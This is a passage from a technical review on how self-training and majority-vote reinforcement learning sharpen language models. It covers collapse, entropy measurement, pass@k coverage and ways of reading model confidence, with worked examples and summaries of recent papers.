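The paper concludes that self-training mostly sharpened the model, and notes that a vote over nine first-stage samples beat a single last-stage sample. Vote accuracy rose 7.9 points, which suggests that the model also learned something new, but nine samples are too few to be sure, because first-stage vote accuracy was still rising, from 44.2% with seven samples to 46.1% with nine.

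Sharpening makes a majority vote over a few samples more reliable even when the model's top answer never changes. If a calibrated model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a majority of nine samples picks the top answer 73% of the time, and the vote is correct 55% of the time. After full sharpening, every sample is the top answer, so the vote is correct 60% of the time. The developer can avoid mistaking this gain for new accuracy by adding samples until vote accuracy levels off for both versions of the model.

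Sharpening over whole responses can also change which answer is most probable. Suppose ten different responses, each with probability 0.06, give one answer, and a single response with probability 0.40 gives another. The first answer has a total probability of 0.60, so it is more probable than the second. After squaring the response probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, the second answer is more probable, at 0.82. Vote accuracy can therefore rise or fall merely because the model had more ways of writing one answer than another.

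Some apparent gains are measurement noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same evaluation on Qwen3-8B without self-training as on their self-trained models. With one response per problem at temperature zero, the model appeared to learn 6 of 200 problems and forget 9 between two evaluations. With 128 samples per problem, it appeared to solve 7 of 25 competition problems that it had never solved in the first evaluation.

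Xu and colleagues therefore evaluated the untrained model repeatedly to measure how often such changes occur by chance. Compared with this control, training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 competition problems that the base model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved results on at most two.

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) report a more favourable result in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. Their method, CANON, is a form of on-policy self-distillation. They give the teacher one of the model's own solutions that reached the majority answer among 32 samples, instead of a reference solution. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 83 competition problems without an answer key. Its sampled accuracy rose from 66.0% to 76.5% on those problems and by 2.5 to 7.0 points on three other benchmarks.

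Gkountouras and colleagues argue that this was more than sharpening, because majority-vote accuracy also rose on the harder benchmarks and the model solved problems it had failed in 32 earlier attempts. The rise in vote accuracy is the better evidence, since the untrained model in *Phantom Gains* also appeared to solve new problems. But two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one changed majority answer can move vote accuracy by 3.3 points.

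### Self-reward and coverage

A model trained only on its own responses receives no outside information about which are right, so it is not obvious why its accuracy should improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the model may give high probability to good responses that it rarely produces. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known algorithm can always do it efficiently.

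In their framework, a self-reward scores each response by how certain the model is of it, with no outside feedback. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards responses with a high self-reward. The theory mainly uses the log probability under the model before training:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \ln p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

One way to sharpen is best-of-$N$ fine-tuning. The developer samples $N$ responses to each question, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. Another is reinforcement learning that maximises the self-reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The exact solution is a power distribution,

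$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

so $\beta = 1$ squares the response probabilities and a smaller $\beta$ sharpens them more.

The number of samples this takes depends on how often the base model produces its most probable response, $y^*(x)$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

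If the most probable response to every question has a probability of 0.01, the coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 100, which is the average number of draws needed to see that response once. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities provably needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning comes close to this limit. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can need far fewer samples.

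Coverage here concerns the model's most probable response, whereas in studies of repeated sampling the word usually refers to whether a correct answer appears among the samples. The theorems guarantee that training can reach the most probable response, but only experiments can establish whether that response tends to be correct.

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per question and kept the most probable one. This was more accurate than ordinary sampling for every pair of model and task they tried. They then fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on responses selected this way. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the fine-tuned model's accuracy with ordinary sampling was 19% higher, in relative terms, than the original model's accuracy under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. On the easier GSM8K problems, the gain was only 2%. Both figures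 come from the best checkpoint during training, so they somewhat overstate the gain.

Selecting by certainty sometimes reduced accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B, which was weak on some of the tasks, high probability was a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the most probable responses tended to be short and leave out the reasoning. Where selection does work, a correlation between certainty and correctness explains why sampled accuracy rises, but it does not make the new probabilities calibrated.

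### Training on the majority vote

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse reinforcement learning that rewards a response for agreeing with the majority answer. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind has no answer key. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The update that best satisfies the training objective gives

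$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each update multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$, which doubles them if $\beta$ is about 1.44. Starting from $p = 0.6$, five updates raise the odds from 1.5 to 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48, and the probability from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.86, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98.

The formula gives the same result whether the majority answer is right or wrong. If a calibrated model chooses between two answers and starts with 60% confidence in its preferred answer on every question, five updates raise its sampled accuracy from 52% to about 60% and its confidence from 60% to 98%.

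He and colleagues prove that, over repeated updates, the majority answer's probability converges to 1. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. These assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1, because a probability can keep rising and still level off at 0.8. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$. If every update reaches $p'$ exactly, the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks to about $e^{-1/\beta}$ of its previous value with each update, or half in the example.

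To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, using 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. Most of their other experiments used votes over eight samples, which are less stable.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time. The reward was the average log probability of the response's tokens, not agreement with a vote. After 100 passes over a problem, the correctness of the greedy answer had changed in only 3 runs, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

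### Why accuracy can later fall

Accuracy may rise and then collapse when a model trains on thousands of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with the answer key, but test accuracy later fell while the reward for agreement kept rising. Accuracy eventually declined in nearly every setting they tried, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had earlier found that held-out accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and recommended stopping early.

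In a calibrated model, pure sharpening over answers raises sampled accuracy to the accuracy of the top answer and keeps it there, so it does not explain the decline. For accuracy to collapse, the top answers generally have to get worse.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three Qwen3 models, the majority answers used as training labels became steadily less accurate before test accuracy dropped sharply. Training remained stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels, which suggests that those labels were the main cause of the drop. A developer with correct answers for even part of the training set could therefore track the accuracy of the majority answers on that part as an early warning.

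*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, during majority-vote training, came to answer "1" to almost every problem, although this was correct for only about 2.4% of them. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. By the end, almost every vote was unanimous, so vote share, used as a measure of confidence, exceeded accuracy by nearly 98 percentage points.

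On very hard problems, accuracy may never rise. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the leading answer's share of the votes approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that majority answers are wrong much more often on harder benchmarks. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) identifies a feature of the training method that makes weak majorities more harmful. A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $f$ of the responses agree with the vote, each of them gets a weight of

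$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each response that gives the most common answer receives an advantage of 0.82 when 60% of responses agree, but 3 when only 10% do. Training therefore reinforces each of these responses most strongly when the vote is least reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* addresses this by withholding positive reward unless the votes are clearly concentrated on one answer.

The size of the training set matters too. In He and colleagues' runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the parameters that all problems share. In Ding's simplified model, problem $i$ has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them are

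$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term $u_i$ is specific to that problem, while $v$ is common to all of them and could represent, for example, a general preference for one particular answer. The strength of $v$'s influence is $\lambda$.

With $N$ training problems, each $u_i$ receives only a $1/N$ share of the training signal, but $v$ receives signal from every problem. While the model is still undecided on many problems, a small accidental imbalance in $v$ grows. A larger training set slows the sharpening of individual problems and gives the imbalance more time to grow, until it can override their separate preferences. Ding estimates the number of problems at which this happens as

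$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less confident.

In Ding's simulations, the majority answer was initially right on 80% of problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the critical number and fell to 50% above it. If confidence ends near 100% in both cases, it exceeds accuracy by about 20 points in the first and 50 in the second. Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse in every run, and adding it back caused collapse again. But forecasts based on the untrained network's parameters underestimated the risk, and Ding did not test the theory on pretrained language models.

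Wrong votes may do less harm than a question-by-question analysis implies, because at practical batch sizes a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question (Wilson, 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*). The rest comes from training on other questions, so wrong votes do serious damage only if their errors push the weights in the same direction.

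In five models, Wilson found no such common direction. Updates from majority votes agreed with updates from the answer key as closely as two separate answer-key updates agreed with each other. Majority-vote training can therefore teach a model more than pure sharpening would. But Wilson compared only individual updates at the checkpoints tested. Over a whole run, training with the answer key still produced higher majority-vote accuracy on held-out questions than majority-vote training did. A drift towards answering "1" to every question is a common error that would not cancel out.

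### When sharpening helps

Sharpening can improve calibration if the model starts out underconfident. With an initial overconfidence gap of $G_0$, the gap after full sharpening is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[c_1(x)] + G_0$$

Full sharpening would take the underconfident model in the earlier example, which was right 95% of the time, from −0.20 to +0.05.

Some reported gains are large enough to suggest that the model was underconfident before training. *Sharpen Without Search* reports a gain of up to 27.3 points in single-response accuracy on GSM8K. A fully calibrated model could gain at most 25 points from sharpening its answers, so either this model was not calibrated at the sampling temperature used, or the training did more than sharpen its answers. Underconfidence before training would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' findings on GSM8K.

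Such gains are not dependable. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned base models to closely match their own power distributions. Accuracy improved only for certain models and tasks, and the results were noisy. They attribute the earlier successes of power sampling to finding responses that were already likely under the base model, not to matching the power distribution.

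Finding those responses is still useful when the model usually produces something else. In the two single-problem runs by He and colleagues where the greedy answer changed from wrong to right, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually right. They later trained the model separately on six other problems, for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The greedy answers to the first two problems again changed from wrong to right, even though the model had not trained on them this time.

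He and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with 32 training problems, chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, the model was badly overconfident on these problems. It was close to unanimous on them, but none of its majority answers was right. Yet the same run improved its accuracy on two sets of competition problems that it had not trained on.

In another experiment, He and colleagues used majority votes to train two mathematics models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. If training had only made each model always give its original majority answer, sampled accuracy would have risen to the original vote accuracy, 37.3% for the smaller model and 50.8% for the larger. Sampled accuracy after training was 48.9% and 68.1%, so at least some wrong majority answers must have become right. The models were tested on the same problems they had trained on,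 though without the correct answers, so this does not show how much they would gain on new ones.

Gkountouras and colleagues compared the gains from CANON problem by problem. Accuracy improved most on problems where the original majority answer was right but had only a modest share of the votes. It hardly changed where the vote was nearly unanimous, and it fell where the model had been confidently wrong.

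## Finding which variety was lost: wording, answers or rare correct answers

Response entropy can fall because the model varies its wording and reasoning less, spreads its probability over fewer answers, or no longer gives correct answers that used to appear once in fifty tries. Confidence computed from the answer distribution doesn't change when only the wording does, and it changes only slightly when a rare correct answer disappears. A developer therefore has to find out which kind of variety the model lost before judging its calibration.

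### Splitting response entropy by answer

The probability of a response is the probability of its answer times the probability of that response among all responses with the same answer. Taking negative logarithms and averaging turns the product into a sum, known as the chain rule for entropy:

$$H_{\text{resp}}(x) = H_{\text{ans}}(x) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, H(Y \mid a, x)$$

Here $H(Y \mid a, x)$ is the entropy of the responses that end in answer $a$. The sum averages this entropy over answers, so it measures how much wording and reasoning vary among responses with the same answer.

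Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and has 46 equally likely ways of writing up each. After self-training it uses only 5 ways for each answer, but the answer probabilities stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Entropy of wording and reasoning, given the answer | 3.829 | 1.609 |
| Response entropy | 4.440 | 2.220 |
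| Confidence in the top answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Response entropy has halved, but the model's answer probabilities are the same as before. So if this holds for every question and the model was calibrated before training, it is still calibrated.

Confidence can also rise while response entropy barely changes. If training had moved the answer probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05 and given the model 70 ways of writing up each answer, confidence would have risen by 25 points, but response entropy would be 4.447 nats, almost exactly where it started.

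*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) makes a finer split by separating correct responses from incorrect ones, then grouping the correct responses with valid reasoning by solution strategy. A model that used algebra and geometry equally often on a problem and now always uses algebra has lost 0.69 nats of strategy entropy. If it still uses both equally often but always phrases each the same way, it has lost only variety in wording. Either change can happen without altering how often the model gives each answer.

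### Estimating entropy from samples

The developer can estimate response entropy by adding the token entropies along each sampled response and averaging the totals. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased whenever the entropy is finite. Averaging the negative log probabilities of the sampled responses is also unbiased, but Ahmed and Singh point out that it is noisier because the result depends on which tokens the sampler drew.

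Suppose every response has 100 tokens, and at each position the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, whatever came before. The token entropies add up to 32.5 nats in every response, so one sample gives the exact entropy of the response distribution. The negative log probability of a response also averages 32.5 nats, but its standard deviation is 6.6 nats.

Training logs usually record the average entropy per token, not the total for the response, and the average can mislead when response length changes. Suppose a response has 10 positions where the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and 90 where it gives one token a probability of 1. The total entropy is 6.93 nats, or 0.069 per token. If training removes 50 of the predictable tokens, the average doubles to 0.139 while the total stays the same.

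Real responses contain many such predictable tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while a fifth were above 0.672 nats. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "suppose" or "however", where the reasoning could take a different direction.

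Average token entropy can also fall just because the model is right more often. Yu and colleagues found that incorrect responses generally had higher token entropy than correct ones, even on the same questions. If incorrect responses average 0.6 nats per token and correct ones 0.3, a rise in sampled accuracy from 40% to 70% lowers the overall average from 0.48 to 0.39, even if neither group's average changes.

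To estimate answer entropy, the developer samples $n$ responses, extracts the final answers and computes the entropy of their shares. With few samples the estimate is biased downward, usually more so for the more varied version of the model. If a model spreads its probability equally over ten answers before training and gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards, its answer entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.33 nats, a drop of 1.98. With ten samples from each version, the estimates average 1.77 and 0.27, a drop of only 1.50.

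McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested corrections for this bias after grouping answers by meaning. One of them, the Chao–Shen estimator, comes from ecology, where researchers have to allow for species they have not yet seen. If $f_1$ answers appear exactly once, it estimates that the answers in the sample cover a fraction $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$ of the model's probability. It then scales each observed share $\hat{p}_i$ by that fraction and gives rare answers more weight:

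$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

If ten samples contain one answer five times, another twice and three others once each, $\hat{C}$ is 0.7 and the correction raises the entropy estimate from 1.36 to 1.81 nats. On a set of biomedical questions, McCabe and colleagues compared ten-sample estimates with a reference based on 100 samples. Depending on the model, the mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 without correction and 0.96 to 1.31 with Chao–Shen. The correction fails if all the answers differ, because $\hat{C}$ is then zero. Both versions of the model need the same number of samples, whichever estimator the developer chooses.

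The two versions of the model also need the same decoding settings. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes them to 0.91 and 0.09, and the entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.30 nats without any training. Truncation may also remove rare answers from both versions, which would hide any loss caused by training.

Responses with no readable answer can also distort measurements of answer entropy. Suppose that before training, 40% of a model's responses have no readable answer, 42% give answer A and 18% give answer B. Training then teaches the model to finish every response in the required format, and the shares become 70% for A and 30% for B. If the developer counts a missing answer as a separate answer, answer entropy falls from 1.04 to 0.61 nats and confidence in A appears to rise by 28 percentage points, even though A's share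 of the readable answers was 70% both before and after training.

Such problems are common in base models. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, had to extend their answer extraction because a base model often wrote its answers in forms the checker did not accept, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. Answers can also go missing during training. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, responses began to hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Treating missing answers as one answer would give that model an answer entropy close to zero, which would wrongly suggest certainty. The developer should therefore report the share of unreadable responses separately and compute answer entropy both with and without them.

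### Token and answer entropy after reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues measured token and answer entropy for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using an answer key to determine the rewards. They drew 32 responses per question from each trained model and its starting model on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives averages over the benchmarks. Its fourth column, length times token entropy, is a rough substitute for response entropy.

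| Trained model | Token entropy (nats) | Tokens per response | Length × token entropy | Answer entropy (nats) | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 10,422 → 6,479 | 4,600 → 3,400 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1,426 → 4,989 | 260 → 1,400 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 7,745 → 6,995 | 2,900 → 1,600 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 69.2% → 75.2% |
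| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 7,745 → 10,096 | 2,900 → 1,600 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 69.2% → 74.7% |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 6,755 → 8,697 | 2,200 → 1,200 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 75.4% → 79.6% |

Answer entropy fell for all five models, but token entropy rose for ProRL and DAPO-32B. ProRL's responses became so much shorter that its response entropy probably fell. DAPO-32B's responses became much longer, so its response entropy probably rose more than fivefold, yet its answer entropy dropped by one nat. A developer who watched only token entropy would have concluded that these two models had become less certain.

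The products are approximate, because entropy per token may vary with length and because Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with truncation. They still show that very little of the response entropy comes from the answers. For ProRL's starting model, answer entropy was 1.30 nats out of roughly 4,600. If the developer subtracted the wording term from the total to estimate answer entropy, the sampling error would be much larger than the answer entropy itself, so the developer has to compute it directly from the answers.

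Token entropy also doesn't reliably show which of two trained models gives more varied answers. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same model, but Skywork-OR1-7B ended with lower token entropy and slightly higher answer entropy on all five benchmarks. Wu and colleagues did not measure calibration, so we can't tell from their figures whether the added confidence was warranted.

Some of the fall in token entropy reflects tidier text. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. In the early stage, when accuracy was rising fast, entropy fell most on tokens unrelated to the task, including "ornament", "whim" and "flirt", while digits, brackets and operators became more frequent. The model also produced fewer responses with missing or repeated answer boxes, garbled text or mixed languages.

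Entropy fell fastest in the incorrect responses. Removing stray words can leave every answer unchanged, so the entropy lost this way may be unrelated to confidence. But Deng and colleagues ranked tokens by how far their entropy fell, and a token can rank high while contributing little to the total entropy lost. The ranking therefore does not show that most of the lost entropy was harmless.

Other tokens can become less predictable during the same kind of training. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, the tokens that started with the highest entropy tended to gain the most entropy. At the end of training, the fifth of positions with the highest entropy still overlapped with the original top fifth by more than 86%. Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls if the way a model begins an argument stays unpredictable but its arguments increasingly lead to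 the same answer.

The most worrying falls in answer entropy are on questions the model cannot solve. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, drew 256 responses per question from two small Qwen models before and after RLVR, and grouped the questions by how often the original model had answered them correctly. Average answer entropy fell in every group, including the questions the original model had never or almost never solved. For the smaller model, the success rate on training questions in those groups rose by only about half a percentage point. Most of the probability that shifted must therefore have moved from some wrong answers to others, which usually means higher confidence in a wrong top answer.

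This is a warning sign for those questions, but it exaggerates the problem for the model as a whole. Even a calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. Across all test questions, the smaller model's majority-vote accuracy rose from 72.0% to 80.8%, so some of its added confidence was warranted. Kim and colleagues also used a different prompt for the smaller model after training, which could have affected its entropy. The larger model had the same prompt both times, and its answer entropy fell too.

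### Rare correct answers and coverage

A model can lose correct answers that were never its top answer. Coverage measures this loss by asking whether a correct answer appears at least once among $k$ samples. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A correct answer with a probability of 2% gives a pass@64 of $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. If training eliminates that answer, pass@64 falls to zero on that question. Confidence in the top answer rises by at most two percentage points, if all the freed probability goes to it. If this happened on every question in a test, coverage would fall from about 73% to zero, while the overconfidence gap would grow by no more than two points.

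Confidence can also rise sharply with almost no loss of coverage, as the second row of this table shows. The top answer is wrong in both rows.

| Probability of the correct answer | Pass@64 | Confidence in the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% → 0% | 73% → 0% | rises by at most 2 points |
| 30% → 5% | nearly 100% → 96% | 70% → 95% |

Log loss, unlike confidence in the top answer, rises sharply when a rare correct answer disappears. It is 3.9 nats when the correct answer has a probability of 2%, and higher when the probability is lower. A gap between log loss and entropy may therefore come partly from the loss of rare correct answers.

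To estimate pass@$k$, evaluators usually draw $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, use the standard unbiased estimator, which gives the chance that a random selection of $k$ of those responses contains a correct one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

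With two correct responses out of 128, the estimate of pass@64 is 75%.

A model may still be able to produce a correct response even if none appears in the samples. After zero successes in $n$ independent samples, the 95% upper limit on the success probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 4.6% for 64 samples, 1.2% for 256 and 0.04% for 8,192. If a correct answer's probability stays at 2%, it will appear in one set of 64 samples and be missing from the next about 20% of the time, so it will seem to have been lost. It will be missing from the first set and appear in the second equally often, so it will seem to be new. Testing the original model twice, as Xu and colleagues did in *Phantom Gains*, shows how many such changes to expect by chance.

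### Gained and lost solutions

Wu and colleagues recorded which questions each model solved at least once, mostly using between 1,024 and 8,192 samples per question. Of 3,404 questions, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model had missed, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. All eight trained models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained.

Chance alone would produce gains and losses about equally often, so 175 losses against 48 gains is strong evidence that ProRL lost coverage. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, had 23 losses against 16 gains, which could easily be noise. With so many samples, a question can also look solved because the checker occasionally accepts a wrong response.

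Lost coverage is easy to miss in ordinary accuracy scores. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, using the same starting model and dataset. With one sample, the reinforcement-learning model was more accurate than the fine-tuned model, 40.8% against 36.0%. But with 256 samples it solved only 55.2% of the problems, while the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% and the starting model 63.2%.

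Kim and colleagues found much less change. The smaller model's pass@256 on the test questions went from 97.2% to 97.0%, even though its answer entropy had fallen at every level of difficulty. Of 18 questions that the original model had answered correctly one to four times in 256 attempts, three had no correct responses after training. They see this as part of a pattern in which training sacrifices performance on the hardest questions. But if a question's success rate stayed at two in 256, another 256 attempts would still produce no correct responses about 13% of the time, so three out of 18 is close to what chance would produce.

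The proposed mechanism is still plausible. The training method compares the responses to each question with one another, so a question contributes nothing to an update if all its responses are wrong. With eight responses, each with a 2% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 85% of the time. Easier questions therefore determine most of the updates, and those updates can lower the probability of the rare correct answers to harder questions.

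Losing solution strategies may also reduce coverage. Yu and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning methods and estimated how many distinct strategies each model still used in its correct solutions. One method, GTPO, reduced token entropy almost to zero. It kept the fewest strategies at both model sizes, and pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger, although accuracy with greedy decoding improved for both. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have better coverage, but the comparison includes only five or six models of each size and one training run per model.

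Researchers disagree about whether RLVR shrinks or expands the set of problems a model can solve. Those who argue for shrinkage point to original models that overtake their trained versions when both have many attempts. Those who argue for expansion point to long training runs that produced solutions the original model had not found. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that both can happen, at different stages. They derive the expected change in the logit $z_v$ of a token $v$:

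$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,\hat{A}(v) - \sum_{u \neq v} \pi(u)\,\hat{A}(u)\Big]$$

In this formula $\pi(v)$ is the token's probability, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\hat{A}$ the advantage, which is positive for tokens that lead to better-than-average rewards. Because of the factor $\pi(v)$, a rare token's probability hardly changes at first, however good the token is. Probability moves to good tokens that the model already produces often, and coverage may shrink. Once those tokens are close to certain, their updates become small, and an even better rare token can start to gain probability.

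The derivation treats one token at a time, and the order it predicts does not always appear in practice. When Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 training steps, pass@256 on Minerva rose from 62.5% to 62.9% by step 120 and then fell to 58.5%. A longer run might have reached the expansion stage, although ProRL's much longer training still lost more solutions than it gained.

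The totals can also hide changes in which problems the model can solve. Using 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, the Deng group found that training enabled the model to solve some new problems but also made it lose the ability to solve others. A developer planning another round of self-training should therefore track coverage for each question, since a filter can keep a correct answer only if the model still produces it.

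## Choosing which confidence to test

Self-training can raise one measure of a model's confidence by 20 points and leave another unchanged for the same answers, so the developer has to choose a measure before comparing confidence with accuracy. Four common measures are the probability the model gives a multiple-choice option, the share of sampled answers that agree, the model's true-or-false check of its own answer, and a confidence percentage that it writes out.

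### How to compute each reading

For a multiple-choice question, the developer ends the prompt where the answer letter belongs and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability goes to other tokens, so the developer divides by the total for the letters:

$$c_{\text{option}} = \max_k \frac{p_\theta(k \mid x)}{\sum_j p_\theta(j \mid x)}$$

Reading the answer letter's probability takes a single pass through the model and suits models that answer at once. When a model reasons first, that probability depends on the reasoning already written. If 70% of a model's attempts end in A and 30% in B, the letter at the end of any one attempt can still have a probability close to 1.

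Sample agreement also works for open questions. The developer draws $M$ responses, uses the function $B$ to group those whose answers mean the same, and takes the share of the largest group:

$$c_{\text{share}} = \max_a \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[B(x, y_j) = a]$$

With few samples, the share of answers in the largest group tends to be too high, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model gives two answers 50% each, the largest share averages 64% with 8 samples and 56% with 50. If the model always gives the same answer after self-training, this error disappears, so small samples understate how much its confidence rose.

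The self-check is known as P(True). In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full response, then judges whether the answer is true or false. The developer reads the probability of the token that stands for "true". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) adds a variant that needs no token probabilities, in which the developer asks the model many times and takes the share of "True" replies.

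To get a stated percentage, the developer asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and divides the number by 100. The request can come with the question or after the answer. Many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, so a stated percentage may be the easiest confidence measure for their users to get.

### What sharpening changes directly

Option probability and sample share both come from the model's distribution over answers, so sharpening that distribution raises them automatically. P(True) comes from the model's distribution over "true" and "false" under a different prompt, so training on answers to ordinary questions affects it only through the weights the two tasks share.

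If the sharpening does spread to the self-check, squaring and renormalizing its probabilities too, a P(True) of 0.60 rises to 0.69, but one of 0.45 falls to 0.40. Each value moves further from 0.5.

Mean stated confidence can also fall. If a model writes "70%" in 60% of its replies and "95%" in the other 40%, its mean stated confidence is 80%. Squaring the 60% and 40% and renormalizing makes "70%" more frequent, and the mean drops to about 78%.

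Alternatively, the stated percentage may hardly change during self-training. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found a mean stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as happens when stated confidence responds too little to difficulty. If such a model's stated confidence stays at 88% while self-training raises its accuracy to 88%, the overconfidence gap closes, although its stated confidence has not improved.

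Training can also change a model's stated confidence while barely changing its answers. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that states confidence $p$ receives a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If its answer is right with probability $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest at $p = q$. Training on this reward cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead reshapes the answer distribution by rewarding responses for both correctness and agreement with other samples. It does not train stated confidence.

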